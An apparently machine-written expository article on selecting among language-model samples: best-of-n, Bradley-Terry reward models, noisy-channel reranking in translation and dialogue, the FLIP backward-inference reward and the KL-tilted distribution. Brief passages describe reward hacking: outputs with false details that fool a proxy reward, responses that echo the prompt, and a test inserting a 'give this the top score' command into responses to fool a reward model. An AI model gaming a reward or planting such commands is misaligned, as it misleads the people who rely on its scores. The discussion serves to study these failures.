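# Combining a pretrained language model's prior with a learned reward at selection time

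## Language models, reward models and selection among samples

A language model can produce many different responses to one prompt, and the system running it must choose one to return. The system can use the probability the language model assigns to each response, which reflects how plausible the text is as a continuation of the prompt. It can also use a reward model, a second network trained on judgments of quality that maps a prompt and a response to a single number. Selection methods use these two quantities to pick an output without changing the language model's parameters, whereas reinforcement learning uses the same kind of reward to change them.

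The language model's probability and the reward model's score can disagree, and either can favor a worse answer. A bland answer may be more probable than a good one, and an answer full of errors may get the highest reward score. The quality of the selected answer therefore depends heavily on how the two are combined and on the number of candidates.

### The probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Sampling draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats until it draws a special end-of-text token. The probability of a whole response y with tokens y₁, …, y_T is then a product, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes in this form:

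π_ref(y | x) = π_ref(y₁ | x) × π_ref(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π_ref(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here π_ref is the base model, the language model that generates the candidates. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is their product, 0.36, whose natural logarithm is about −1.02. Practitioners usually work with the logarithm because it turns the product into a sum. Every factor is at most 1, so long responses tend to have lower probabilities than short ones regardless of quality, which is a problem for any method that compares responses of different lengths.

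Strictly, the prior that governs which candidates appear is the model's distribution after any fine-tuning and sampling adjustments. The "base" model may already have been fine-tuned. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) drew their candidates from a pretrained model that they had fine-tuned on Reddit posts and the posters' own summaries. Most systems also apply a temperature, a number that sharpens the distribution over next tokens when it is below 1 and flattens it when it is above 1.

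The probability a language model gives a text is a poor measure of the text's quality. Stiennon and colleagues point out that maximum-likelihood training makes no distinction between an invented fact and a harmless choice among synonyms, and that it spreads probability over all the human-written examples, including bad ones. On pairs of summaries from models they had optimised with human feedback, the log-probability under a supervised model agreed with human labellers at most 50% of the time, no better than chance, while their reward models agreed 62% of the time. This is probably a hard test, since both summaries in a pair came from a model already trained to please the labellers, but it is also where a selection rule is most useful.

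### Learning a reward from comparisons

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to grade one answer on an absolute scale, so most reward models learn from pairs. The usual recipe takes a language model, adds a small output layer that produces one number, and fits that number to human choices. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ as

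P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r̂(x, y₁)) / [exp(r̂(x, y₁)) + exp(r̂(x, y₂))] = σ(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))

where r̂ is the reward model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 point gives 0.73, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)), with y_w the response that the person chose and y_l the one the person rejected. If the chosen response already leads by 3 points, the pair adds only 0.05 to the loss. If it trails by 3, the pair adds 3.05, and training pushes the two scores hard in the other direction. The choices need not come from people: as Murphy describes, developers can ask another language model to judge the pairs and fit the same formula to its verdicts.

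The loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 2 from every score for another changes neither the differences nor the loss. The comparisons therefore cannot determine the overall level of the scores for any given prompt. A trained network will still output scores at some level, since it shares its parameters across prompts, but no comparison in the data tests that level.

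Researchers set the zero point of reward scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the reference summaries in the dataset averaged 0, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the initial model's average reward to 0. Such a convention fixes the average score over a dataset but does not determine how score levels differ between prompts.

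The unknown constant in a prompt's reward scores doesn't affect the choice among answers to that prompt, because it shifts all their scores equally. But it makes a rule such as "stop sampling once an answer scores above 2" unreliable, since the threshold may be too easy to meet on one prompt and impossible on another. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) avoids this problem by replacing each score with its rank within the prompt, that is, the probability that a fresh sample from the language model would score lower.

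Tasks with checkable answers allow a different kind of training. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one correct or incorrect by its final answer, and trained a "verifier" to predict the mark. The verifier outputs an estimated probability of correctness, so its scores have a fixed scale and can be compared across problems. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, and the later sections also treat it as a reward model.

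### True reward and proxy reward

The true reward, r*, is the quality the designer wants, such as correctness or the reader's considered approval. The reward model's score, r̂, is a proxy reward. The two differ even when training goes well. Some of the solutions that Cobbe and colleagues marked correct had reached the right number by flawed reasoning, so even a verifier that reproduced every mark would have scored some flawed solutions as correct.

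Stiennon and colleagues tested their summary-scoring model on edited summaries. When they swapped the roles of the people in a reference summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. They also asked labellers to make small edits that improved a summary. When the edit made the summary shorter, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The model was a decent proxy, sensitive to meaning in most cases but biased toward longer summaries. Selecting the highest-scoring candidate will tend to pick out cases where such errors raise the score.

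The true reward is hard to observe because human judgments are expensive and people disagree. In the same summarisation project, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of a set of comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used a substitute in their experiments. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" reward model, as the true reward. They then used it to label comparisons on which they trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. This makes the true reward of any output easy to compute, but it replaces human judgment with a network that has flaws of its own.

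### Best-of-n and where it came from

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model for selection. It draws n responses independently from the base model, scores each with the reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. The base model does not change, and n is the only setting.

Best-of-n is a form of reranking, which reorders a fixed list of candidates by a score other than the one that produced the list. Reranking is the broader term because the list can come from any source, such as a search for the most probable outputs. The literature uses these names loosely. Gao and colleagues treat "best-of-n", "rejection sampling" and "reranking" as synonyms, and *V-STaR* uses "Best-of-k". "Rejection sampling" is an unfortunate name because in statistics it means accepting or discarding each draw so that the accepted draws exactly follow a chosen target distribution, which best-of-n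 does not do.

A handful of papers introduced the method to work on large language models. Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They sampled between 8 and 512 summaries, took the one with the highest score, and added some of the selected summaries to the training data for later reward models. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied it to long answers that a model wrote after browsing the web, returning the answer that the reward model ranked highest among 4, 16 or 64. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the one that the verifier ranked highest. They credit Nichols and colleagues with an earlier version of the idea, a 2020 "sample-and-rank" method for collaborative storytelling whose training signal came from human workers' preferences.

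Sampling several responses and selecting one is now part of what researchers call test-time scaling, the use of extra computation when a model answers. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers this and related practices, lists best-of-n alongside longer reasoning, voting among sampled answers, and search. It treats verifiers and rerankers as a separate category of external resource that a system can use. Jacobson and colleagues call best-of-n widely used and study how to serve it live to many users at once, where a larger n increases waiting time as well as computation. Their method draws a first batch of responses, then uses the scores and the time the batch took to decide whether a second batch is worth the delay.

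### An example with four outputs

The calculations from here on use a small example with made-up numbers. A user asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, and the base model can produce only four outputs.

| Output | Description | Prior π_ref | Proxy reward r̂ | True reward r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bland, correct | 0.60 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | Precise, correct | 0.30 | 2 | 0.9 |
| C | Off topic | 0.09 | 0 | 0.1 |
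| D | Fluent, with false details that raise the proxy reward | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

A single random draw from the base model has an expected true reward of 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.579. A selection method is worth using only if its expected true reward is higher.

Neither the language model's probabilities nor the proxy reward alone does better than drawing at random. Always returning the most probable output, A, gives a true reward of 0.5, and always returning the output with the highest proxy reward, D, gives a true reward of 0. The reward model orders A, B and C correctly, and its one mistake is on D, the rarest output. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its scores imply a 73% probability that a person would prefer D to B.

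Selection changes the distribution of what the user sees, and the standard measure of the change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the distribution of selected outputs, then

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 if selection leaves the distribution unchanged, and it grows as selection concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely produces. Always returning A gives a divergence of log(1/0.60), or 0.51 nats, while always returning B gives 1.20 and always returning D gives 4.61. KL divergence does not measure quality. Gao and colleagues point out that a model can move far in KL without any change in either reward, and that a small, well-aimed move can change its behaviour substantially.

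The base model's prior can affect the outcome in two ways. The first is as a term in the score. The method adds a multiple of the reward to each candidate's log-probability and ranks the candidates by the sum. In the example, a multiplier of 1 leads to a good choice, B. D's reward is 1 point higher than B's, but its log-probability is 3.4 lower. A is more probable than B, but the difference in log-probability is only 0.7, less than B's 1-point advantage in reward. The multiplier of 1 is an assumption, however. Bradley-Terry rewards are measured in log-odds in a comparison between two answers, while log-probability measures how surprising a text is, and neither network's training guarantees that one unit of reward is equivalent to one unit of log-probability.

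The other way is best-of-n, in which the prior acts only through sampling. The base model determines which candidates exist, and selection among them depends only on the reward. Best-of-n therefore depends heavily on the variety of the samples. Cobbe and colleagues trained their solution generator for only two passes over the data, because with longer training its samples became too alike and the chance that at least one of 100 was right fell. The prior also gives a different kind of protection. A score with a prior term can rank D below another candidate on the list, whereas best-of-n returns D whenever it is drawn, so the only protection is that the base model produces D, on average, once in a hundred draws.

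## The noisy-channel decomposition in translation and dialogue

Translation researchers were combining a language model's prior with a second score long before reward models existed. In their method, the noisy channel, both terms are log-probabilities, so Bayes' rule fixes how much each should count, at least when both models are exact. (Some authors also use the phrase for a generator that makes random errors, which is a different idea.)

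Let x be a sentence to translate and y a candidate translation. The probability of the pair factors in two ways, p(y | x) p(x) and p(x | y) p(y). Setting them equal and dividing by p(x) gives

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The input x stays the same while the system compares candidates, so p(x) is a constant and drops out:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y)

Under the noisy-channel decomposition, the best translation of an input x is the y with the largest log p(x | y) + log p(y). The direct model is p(y | x). The channel model, p(x | y), gives the probability of the input given the output. The language model, p(y), is a prior that does not depend on the input. It differs from the prior π_ref(y | x) of a model answering a prompt, which depends on the prompt and is therefore a direct model.

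If all three models were exact, the two sides would rank every candidate identically and the extra models would waste computation. Any gain has to come from correcting errors in the direct model that the other two don't share.

One reason to expect such a gain is that p(y) can learn from any text in the output language, while a direct model needs pairs of inputs and outputs, which are often scarce. *The Neural Noisy Channel* (Yu, Blunsom and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of Swahili and English, where translations between the two are rare but English text is abundant.

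The other reason lies in the form of the channel probability, which is a product over the words of the input:

p(x | y) = p(x₁ | y) × p(x₂ | x₁, y) × … × p(x_S | x₁, …, x_S₋₁, y)

The channel model's product has one factor for each input word. If the translation y leaves out a phrase, the words of that phrase become hard to predict from y, so their factors shrink and the score falls. The direct model's product runs over the output words, so an omitted word has no factor. An invented detail lowers the direct model's score directly, but it lowers the channel model's score only if it makes the input harder to predict. The two models should therefore be good at catching different mistakes.

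### From exact Bayes to tuned weights

The name comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, in which a receiver has to infer the original message from a signal altered by noise. In 1993 Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM applied this idea to translation. To translate French into English, they treated the French sentence as an English one that had passed through a noisy channel, and looked for the English sentence most likely to have produced it. Their channel models described how individual English words produce French ones, and could be fairly crude about grammar because the language model kept the English well formed. According to Yu and colleagues, researchers also applied the decomposition to speech recognition, spelling correction and question answering.

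Real component models are not exact, and then equal weighting has no special claim. In 2002 Franz Och and Hermann Ney replaced the product with a log-linear model:

p(y | x) = exp(Σ_m λ_m h_m(x, y)) / Σ_y′ exp(Σ_m λ_m h_m(x, y′))

Each feature h_m is a number computed from the input and the candidate, and each λ_m is a weight fitted to example translations. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so ranking needs only the weighted sum. Bayes' rule is the special case with two features, log p(x | y) and log p(y), both with weight 1. When the weights can vary, the sum can also include the direct model's log-probability and quantities that aren't probabilities, such as the length of the output. A preference reward can replace the channel model in the same way. However, the weighted sum no longer follows from the rules of probability, and is instead justified by picking good outputs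 on the tuning data.

### Explaining away

A direct model predicts each output word from the input and the output words so far. Often the earlier words nearly determine the next one, so training does little to make the model use the input. Dan Klein and Christopher Manning described this effect, called explaining away, in 2002. *Pretraining the Noisy Channel Model for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) gives a hotel-booking example. The database holds one matching hotel, but after the words "there is" the model tends to continue with "no", a common continuation that contradicts the input.

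Adding a language model to a direct model can make this worse. Substituting Bayes' rule into the combined score gives

p(y | x) p(y)^λ ∝ p(x | y) p(y)^(1+λ)

The direct model already contains the prior, so the extra language model term counts it again. The evidence from the input keeps an exponent of 1 as λ, the language model's weight, grows. When λ is large enough, the system returns fluent text that has little to do with the input.

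A small example shows the arithmetic. Yu and colleagues print a Chinese sentence about consultations "on this issue next week", from which their direct model dropped the issue. Suppose a system has two candidates for such a sentence, one that omits the phrase (Short) and one that keeps it (Full), with these made-up log-probabilities:

| Model | Short | Full | Full minus Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, log p(y \| x) | −4 | −5 | −1 |
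| Language model, log p(y) | −12 | −15 | −3 |
| Channel, log p(x \| y) | −14 | −9 | +5 |

The direct model ranks Short first by 1 nat, or odds of about 2.7 to 1. Adding the language model with weight λ widens the gap to 1 + 3λ, so no positive weight makes Full rank first. The channel and language models together rank Full first by 5 − 3 = 2 nats, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The three models are inconsistent, since an exact direct model would also favor Full by 2 nats if the other two were exact. Even then, adding the language model to the direct model would reduce Full's lead to 2 − 3λ, and any λ above two thirds would select the translation with the missing phrase.

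If the system adds all three, with weight 1 on the direct model and a shared weight λ on the other two, Full leads by 2λ − 1, so it wins only when λ is above 0.5.

Adding a language model to a direct model has had mixed results in practice. In Yu and colleagues' Chinese-English experiment the language model did not improve results, and in their summarisation experiment results got worse as its weight rose. However, it raised accuracy on German noun inflection from 87.68% to 90.31%, and later translation systems gained about 1 point from it. The algebra shows the harm a heavy weight can do, but tuning usually keeps the weight low enough to avoid the worst of it.

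### Scoring unfinished outputs

Neural networks improved channel models but created a new computational problem. Translation systems usually build their output by beam search, which extends several partial translations one word at a time and keeps only the best few at each step. A direct model gives the probabilities of all possible next words in one pass, but a channel model needs a separate pass for each word, because each one changes the translation y that the model conditions on. The channel model also has to predict the input from an unfinished translation.

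Yu and colleagues built a channel model that can score part of the input x against an unfinished translation y. It reads y from left to right and, after each word, either reads another or emits the next word of x. To limit the number of candidates, they used a direct model as a filter. At each step, the direct model proposed the 20 most promising partial outputs, and they kept the 10 with the highest weighted sum of four terms: the log-probabilities from the direct, channel and language models, and the output length. They tuned all four weights on held-out data.

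The translation test used 184,000 Chinese-English sentence pairs and a language model trained on 4.3 million English sentences. Translations were scored with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The direct model scored 23.33, the channel and language models together scored 26.28, and the full combination scored 26.44. The 3-point gain somewhat overstates the method's advantage because the direct model had the same left-to-right reading constraint, which suits Chinese and English poorly since their word orders differ. A standard direct model without the constraint scored 25.27, about 1 point below the full combination.

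The summarisation results isolate the effect of data more clearly. With 1 million sentence-headline pairs, the direct model scored 31.25 on ROUGE-1, a word-overlap measure for summaries. The channel and language models together scored 31.96 when the language model was trained only on the headlines from those pairs, and 32.65 when it was trained on 3.8 million headlines. The full combination scored 33.21, close to the 33.82 of a direct model trained on all 3.8 million pairs. Extra headlines without their articles therefore made up for much of the missing paired data. On 641 test segments, human raters preferred the noisy-channel summary for 212 and the direct one for 135, and rated the summaries for the rest as both good or both bad.

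The decomposition did worse on word inflection. For German nouns, the channel and language models together scored 78.13% without the direct model, which scored 87.68% by itself. Combining all three raised the score to 90.94%.

### Reranking finished translations

Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019), in *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, replaced the special channel model with a standard Transformer trained to translate in the reverse direction, and used its probabilities as the channel score. During beam search, it predicted the entire source from the partial translation, even though it had been trained only on whole sentences. A version trained on partial sentences was only slightly better on short prefixes and 5.7 BLEU worse on full sentences.

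Their score during search was

(1/t) log p(y | x) + (λ/s) [log p(x | y) + log p(y)]

where t is the number of words in the partial translation and s the number in the source. The division keeps the direct term, which grows with every added word, on the same scale as the channel term, which covers the whole source from the start. Without it, the gain over the direct model on German-English test data shrank from 1.9 BLEU to 0.8.

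The bracket is, up to a constant, a second estimate of log p(y | x), so apart from the length scaling, the formula averages two estimates of the same quantity. This may be why separate weights for the channel and language models did no better than one shared weight. A natural comparison is therefore an average of two direct models, which the noisy channel beat by 0.9 BLEU. The comparison isn't quite even, because the language model was trained on 193 million extra English sentences.

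Reranking is simpler, because the channel and language models score each complete translation on the direct model's list only once. Yee and colleagues varied the length of the list on German-English news from 2016, with these BLEU scores:

| Score used to choose | 5 candidates | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct model | 39.1 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 39.2 |
| Direct + language model | 40.0 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
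| Direct + channel | 39.7 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| All three | 40.8 | 41.5 | 42.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the language model alone adds 1.5 points, the channel model alone adds 1.3, and the two together add 4.0. The channel model seems to make the language model safe to use, since it penalizes fluent candidates that don't match the source. The table also shows that a longer list helps only if the score can distinguish better candidates from worse ones. Going from 5 to 100 candidates adds 0.1 points with the direct model's score and 2.4 with all three models' scores combined.

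The researchers measured the 4.0-point gain on the same data they used to tune the weights. On separate test data, with 50 candidates, the gain was 3.2 points for German to English, 2.1 for English to German and 1.2 for Chinese to English.

Scoring during the search with a beam of 5 did about as well as reranking 5 finished candidates (41.0 against 40.8), even though it can steer towards translations that the direct model would never have put on its list. Yee and colleagues found that the channel model gains much more from a longer stretch of translation than the other scores do. Early in a sentence, when the search makes many of its decisions, the channel model has little translated text to use.

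Noisy-channel reranking became part of competitive translation systems. Yee and colleagues report that it was used by the top-ranked entries for translation in both directions between English and German and between English and Russian at the 2019 WMT, an annual translation competition. In *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission* (2021), Tran, Bhosale and colleagues used it as the last selection step for translation between English and seven other languages. They fixed the direct model's weight at 1, tried 1,000 random combinations of the channel weight, language-model weight and length penalty, each between 0 and 2, and kept the combination that performed best on validation data. Their system also combined several large models and fine-tuned them on news, so its competition ranking alone isn't evidence that reranking helped.

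### Computing cost and the size of the channel model

Scoring every partial translation with a full-sized channel model is slow. Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, timed it on a German-English test set with a beam of 5. The direct model took 20 seconds and scored 38.8 BLEU. Adding a language model raised the time to 44 seconds and the score to 39.7, and adding the channel model as well raised them to 550 seconds and 40.5. About half of the improvement came from adding the language model, which took only 24 more seconds.

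They then shrank the channel model, cut its output vocabulary from about 28,000 entries to about 1,050, and scored 3 possible next words for each partial translation instead of 10. One version took 92 seconds and still scored 40.5. Another, with a channel model of 2.7 million parameters instead of 283 million, took 56 seconds and scored 40.2. Three direct models together took 59 seconds and scored 39.5.

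The 2.7-million-parameter model scored only 10.0 BLEU when translating on its own, against 38.0 for the full-sized model, but using it as the channel model lowered the system's score by only 0.3 points. Bhosale and colleagues had guessed that the channel model mainly serves to give low scores to outputs unrelated to the input, which a weak model can do, and this result fits that guess well. Larger channel models did perform better with larger beams, presumably because a longer list contains more candidates that are on topic but subtly wrong.

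Their Romanian-English experiments help show how much of the gain comes from unpaired text. With a beam of 5, the noisy channel improved on the direct model by 3.1 points. They then gave the direct model unpaired English too, using a reverse model to translate it into Romanian and create artificial training pairs, a method called back-translation. This raised the direct model's score from 34.6 to 38.4 and reduced the noisy channel's advantage to 1.2 points. A good part of the original gain therefore came from access to more English, which a direct model can get in other ways. The remaining advantage was not negligible, and a beam of 50 raised it to 2.0 points.

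### Dialogue

Direct dialogue models tend to give short, generic replies. The channel score counteracts this because it measures how probable the conversation is given the reply. "Sure, I can help" could follow thousands of different requests, so the probability of any particular request given that reply is tiny. A reply naming a train from London to Cambridge on Tuesday fits far fewer conversations, so the actual one is much more probable given that reply.

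Liu and colleagues applied this to assistants that book hotels, restaurants and trains. A direct model first extracts what the user wants, such as a destination and a day. The system then looks for a reply, together with a short code for its purpose, that maximises

log p(reply | context) + λ₁ log p(context | reply) + λ₂ log p(reply) + λ₃ × length

where the context includes the extracted request. They tried both reranking and scoring during the search. Unlike Yee and colleagues, they trained the channel model on truncated replies when it was to score unfinished ones.

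The experiments on MultiWOZ, a standard collection of booking dialogues, used a combined score that adds BLEU to the average of two task-success percentages. After pretraining on Reddit discussions and other booking dialogues, the direct model scored 96.05. A noisy-channel model with about the same total number of parameters scored 99.08 with reranking and 100.11 with scoring during search. A version two and a half times larger scored 102.13. Pretraining had a bigger effect than the choice between direct and noisy-channel scoring, since it raised the direct model's score by 13 points. The noisy channel's three component models trained on the same conversations, so its gain can't come from extra unpaired text, unlike much of the gain in translation.

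The noisy channel's replies were also closer to human length, averaging 17.3 tokens, compared with 16.9 for people and 12.9 for the direct model. But the direct model reached 17.7 with a tuned length bonus, so length alone is weak evidence that the channel model was working as intended. Removing one component at a time from the larger system is more informative. On development data, the full combination scored 102.62, and the score fell to 100.93 without the channel model and 99.92 without the language model, so both components helped, the language model slightly more.

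Reranking took 6.92 seconds per turn, only slightly longer than the direct model's 6.48. Scoring during the search took 10.97 seconds and gained about 1 more point.

### What the weighted sum assumes

Equal weights are right only if the component models are calibrated, meaning that a difference of 1 nat in each model's score reflects a difference of 1 nat in the actual log-odds. A channel model whose score differences are too large will dominate the combined score, and giving it a smaller weight roughly corrects for that. A single weight can't correct a model that is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

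Reranking also works only if the list contains a good output. In all these systems, the direct model generates the candidates or filters the next words. If it omits a phrase from every translation it generates, changing the weights cannot restore it. As with best-of-n, longer lists help only if the candidates are varied enough.

Finally, weights chosen on the tuning data have to work on later inputs. They did within news translation, where Yee and colleagues, using 50 candidates, gained 3.5 points on their tuning data and 3.2 on the following year's news. The best weights vary across tasks. Liu and colleagues chose a channel weight of 0.8 for MultiWOZ, 1.2 for a set of restaurant bookings and 0.4 for a set of mostly calendar and weather requests, while the length weight ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. In the example with Short and Full, where the break-even weight was 0.5, lowering the channel weight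 from 0.8 to 0.4 would have changed the answer.

### Inferring the instruction from the response

*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (Wang, Brahman and colleagues, 2026) turns the channel idea into a reward for general-purpose language models. In its method, FLIP, a small language model reads only the response and writes the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The reward is the word overlap between that guess and the real instruction. FLIP doesn't require training a reward model or collecting preferences.

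The overlap measure is F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the guess's words that appear in the original and the share of the original's words that appear in the guess. Suppose the user asked "List three causes of the French Revolution" and the model infers "Give an overview of the French Revolution, focusing on its causes". After removing articles, the original has 6 words, the guess has 9, and they share 4. F1 is 2 × 4 / (6 + 9), or 0.53. The reward is only partial because the response covered the right topic but answered a different request.

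A noisy-channel system would compute log p(x | y) for the actual instruction. FLIP instead generates one likely instruction and measures its similarity to the actual one, which works even with models whose probabilities aren't available. Wang and colleagues describe two earlier methods that are closer to the noisy-channel approach. Both trained language models on text in reverse order and reranked responses by the probability of the query given the response. FLIP also has no term for p(y) or p(y | x), so its score doesn't penalise implausible responses, and in best-of-n only the base model's sampling does.

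Wang and colleagues tested 13 models of up to 8 billion parameters on RewardBench2, where a reward model must pick the best of four responses and guessing gives 25%. FLIP averaged 34.5%. When asked to judge the responses, the same models averaged between 17.3% and 21.0%, depending on how the question was posed. Those figures are below chance because the researchers counted ties and unreadable verdicts as errors. On valid outputs alone, FLIP scored 40.2% and the best judging method scored 34.3%.

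Nearly all of FLIP's advantage over guessing came from the category that tests whether a response stays on topic, where it scored 59.6%. It scored 27.9% on factual accuracy, 27.2% on mathematics and 23.3% on following precise instructions. We would expect this pattern from a channel score, because the same equation can usually be inferred from a wrong solution as from a right one. Trained reward models, where available, did far better. One with 0.6 billion parameters scored 79.5% on the topic category and 71.6% on mathematics, though under a slightly more lenient scoring rule.

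For best-of-n, they drew 16 responses to each of 300 instructions per benchmark from versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They compared FLIP with a cruder reward, the word overlap between the instruction and the response itself:

| Benchmark | One sample | Best of 16, FLIP | Best of 16, direct overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (reward score) | 2.96 | 3.80 | 3.15 |
| MATH (% correct) | 23.67 | 27.13 | 22.33 |
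| Human Interest (reward score) | 29.99 | 31.51 | 24.71 |
| IFEval (% following all instructions) | 54.00 | 62.50 | 52.33 |

FLIP improved all four. Direct overlap made three of them worse, and quality on Human Interest fell steadily as the number of samples grew. A response can get a high overlap score by repeating the question, and a larger sample contains more such responses to choose from.

The same weakness could affect FLIP, since a response that restates the instruction makes the instruction easy to infer. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting text into responses that the benchmark marks as inferior, either a command to give the response the top score or a paraphrase of the instruction. FLIP remained more accurate than the judging methods. They left out exact copies of the instruction because a system can easily detect those. They also trained a model by reinforcement learning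 with FLIP as the reward and checked whether it learned to echo its prompts. Full verbatim repetition fell from 5.3% to 2.3% of responses, and paraphrasing hardly changed, going from 34.3% to 35.3%. These results are encouraging for the most obvious exploit, but the best-of-n runs stopped at 16 samples, and selecting from hundreds would put much more pressure on the reward.

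## Treating the reward as evidence about the output

In the noisy channel, the second score is the probability of something the system has observed, the input x. A preference reward isn't the probability of any observation, so Bayes' rule doesn't directly fix how to combine it with the base model's probability. The usual approach multiplies that probability by the exponential of the reward:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(λ r̂(x, y)) / Z(x)

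Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y′ | x) exp(λ r̂(x, y′)) over all outputs y′, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula defines the tilted distribution, and λ is the selection strength. At λ = 0 the distribution equals the base model, and as λ grows it concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward. The formula follows from an optimisation problem and, under stronger assumptions, from Bayes' rule.

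### Reward minus a penalty on KL divergence

Suppose a designer can choose any distribution π over outputs. Maximising expected reward alone puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse, and point out that it would happen even with a perfect reward. The standard remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the base model:

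J(π) = E_π[r̂(x, y)] − (1/λ) KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms gives

J(π) = (1/λ) [log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π_λ)]

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π_λ. In the example with outputs A to D and λ = 1, the tilted distribution scores 1.42 on this objective, compared with 1.23 for the base model, 0.80 for always returning B, and −1.61 for always returning D.

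Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the same objective, with the coefficient β in place of 1/λ. It trains a network to approximate π_λ, while selection methods approximate π_λ using samples from the base model.

The derivation shows that π_λ is optimal for this objective, but it doesn't justify the objective itself. Korbak and colleagues want the penalty to preserve the model's fluency and diversity. This reason matters less when a system returns one answer per prompt, and they acknowledge that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output. For selection, a better reason for the penalty is probably that the reward model is less reliable on outputs the base model rarely produces.

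### The same distribution from Bayes' rule

Let G = 1 be the event that an output is good. Bayes' rule gives

p(y | x, G = 1) = π_ref(y | x) p(G = 1 | x, y) / p(G = 1 | x)

This is the distribution of a draw from the base model, given that the draw turned out to be good. A verifier's score already estimates p(G = 1 | x, y), so it can go directly into the formula. A system could sample exactly from the posterior that the verifier implies by accepting each draw with probability equal to its score, which is rejection sampling in the statistical sense, but this is slow when good solutions are rare.

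Preference rewards need one more step, which Pandey, Nandwani and colleagues (2024), in *BRAIN*, supply. In the Bradley-Terry formula, exp(r̂) acts as the strength of each response. Pandey and colleagues let the probability of being good stand in for that strength, which gives

p(G = 1 | x, y₁) / p(G = 1 | x, y₂) = exp(r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂))

The probability that an output y is good is then c(x) exp(r̂(x, y)), where c(x) depends only on the prompt x. Normalising the posterior cancels c(x), along with any constant added to all of a prompt's reward scores. The result is the tilted distribution with λ = 1, or another value of λ if the reward is first divided by a scale factor.

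### How far the analogy holds

A probability can't exceed 1, so c(x) has to be small enough to keep the highest-scoring output's probability at or below 1. In the example, D scores 3 and B scores 2, so B's probability of being good is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, even if D is certain to be good. If the base model could also produce a fifth output with a score of 10, B's probability would have to fall below 0.0004, although nothing about B has changed. It seems more accurate to treat exp(r̂) as a relative weight than as a likelihood.

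Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by calling an output good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley-Terry model then gives a real probability,

p(G = 1 | x, y) = σ(r̂(x, y) − r̂(x, y_ref))

and the target becomes π_ref(y | x) times this probability raised to the power λ. Far below the reference, this is nearly the same as the exponential weight, but above the reference the weight levels off. Their example has two responses that people would prefer to the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. The exponential weight multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by 10, whereas the new weight multiplies them by 1.01. It's doubtful that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart, so the factor of 10 is hard to defend.

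Bradley-Terry and Bayes' rule therefore lead to two different posteriors, depending on the definition of "good". The choice matters most when λ is large. With B as the reference and λ = 3, the sigmoid version returns D 7% of the time and has an expected true reward of 0.744, compared with 38% and 0.537 for the exponential version. At λ = 1 the exponential version has a slightly higher expected true reward, 0.681 against 0.658, because the sigmoid also reduces B's advantage over A.

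Neither definition determines λ. Doubling every reward and halving λ leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, so λ can be interpreted only relative to the reward model's scale. Bradley-Terry training sets a scale, but that scale depends on how consistently labellers choose one response over another. If labellers are careless, large differences in quality produce small differences in reward.

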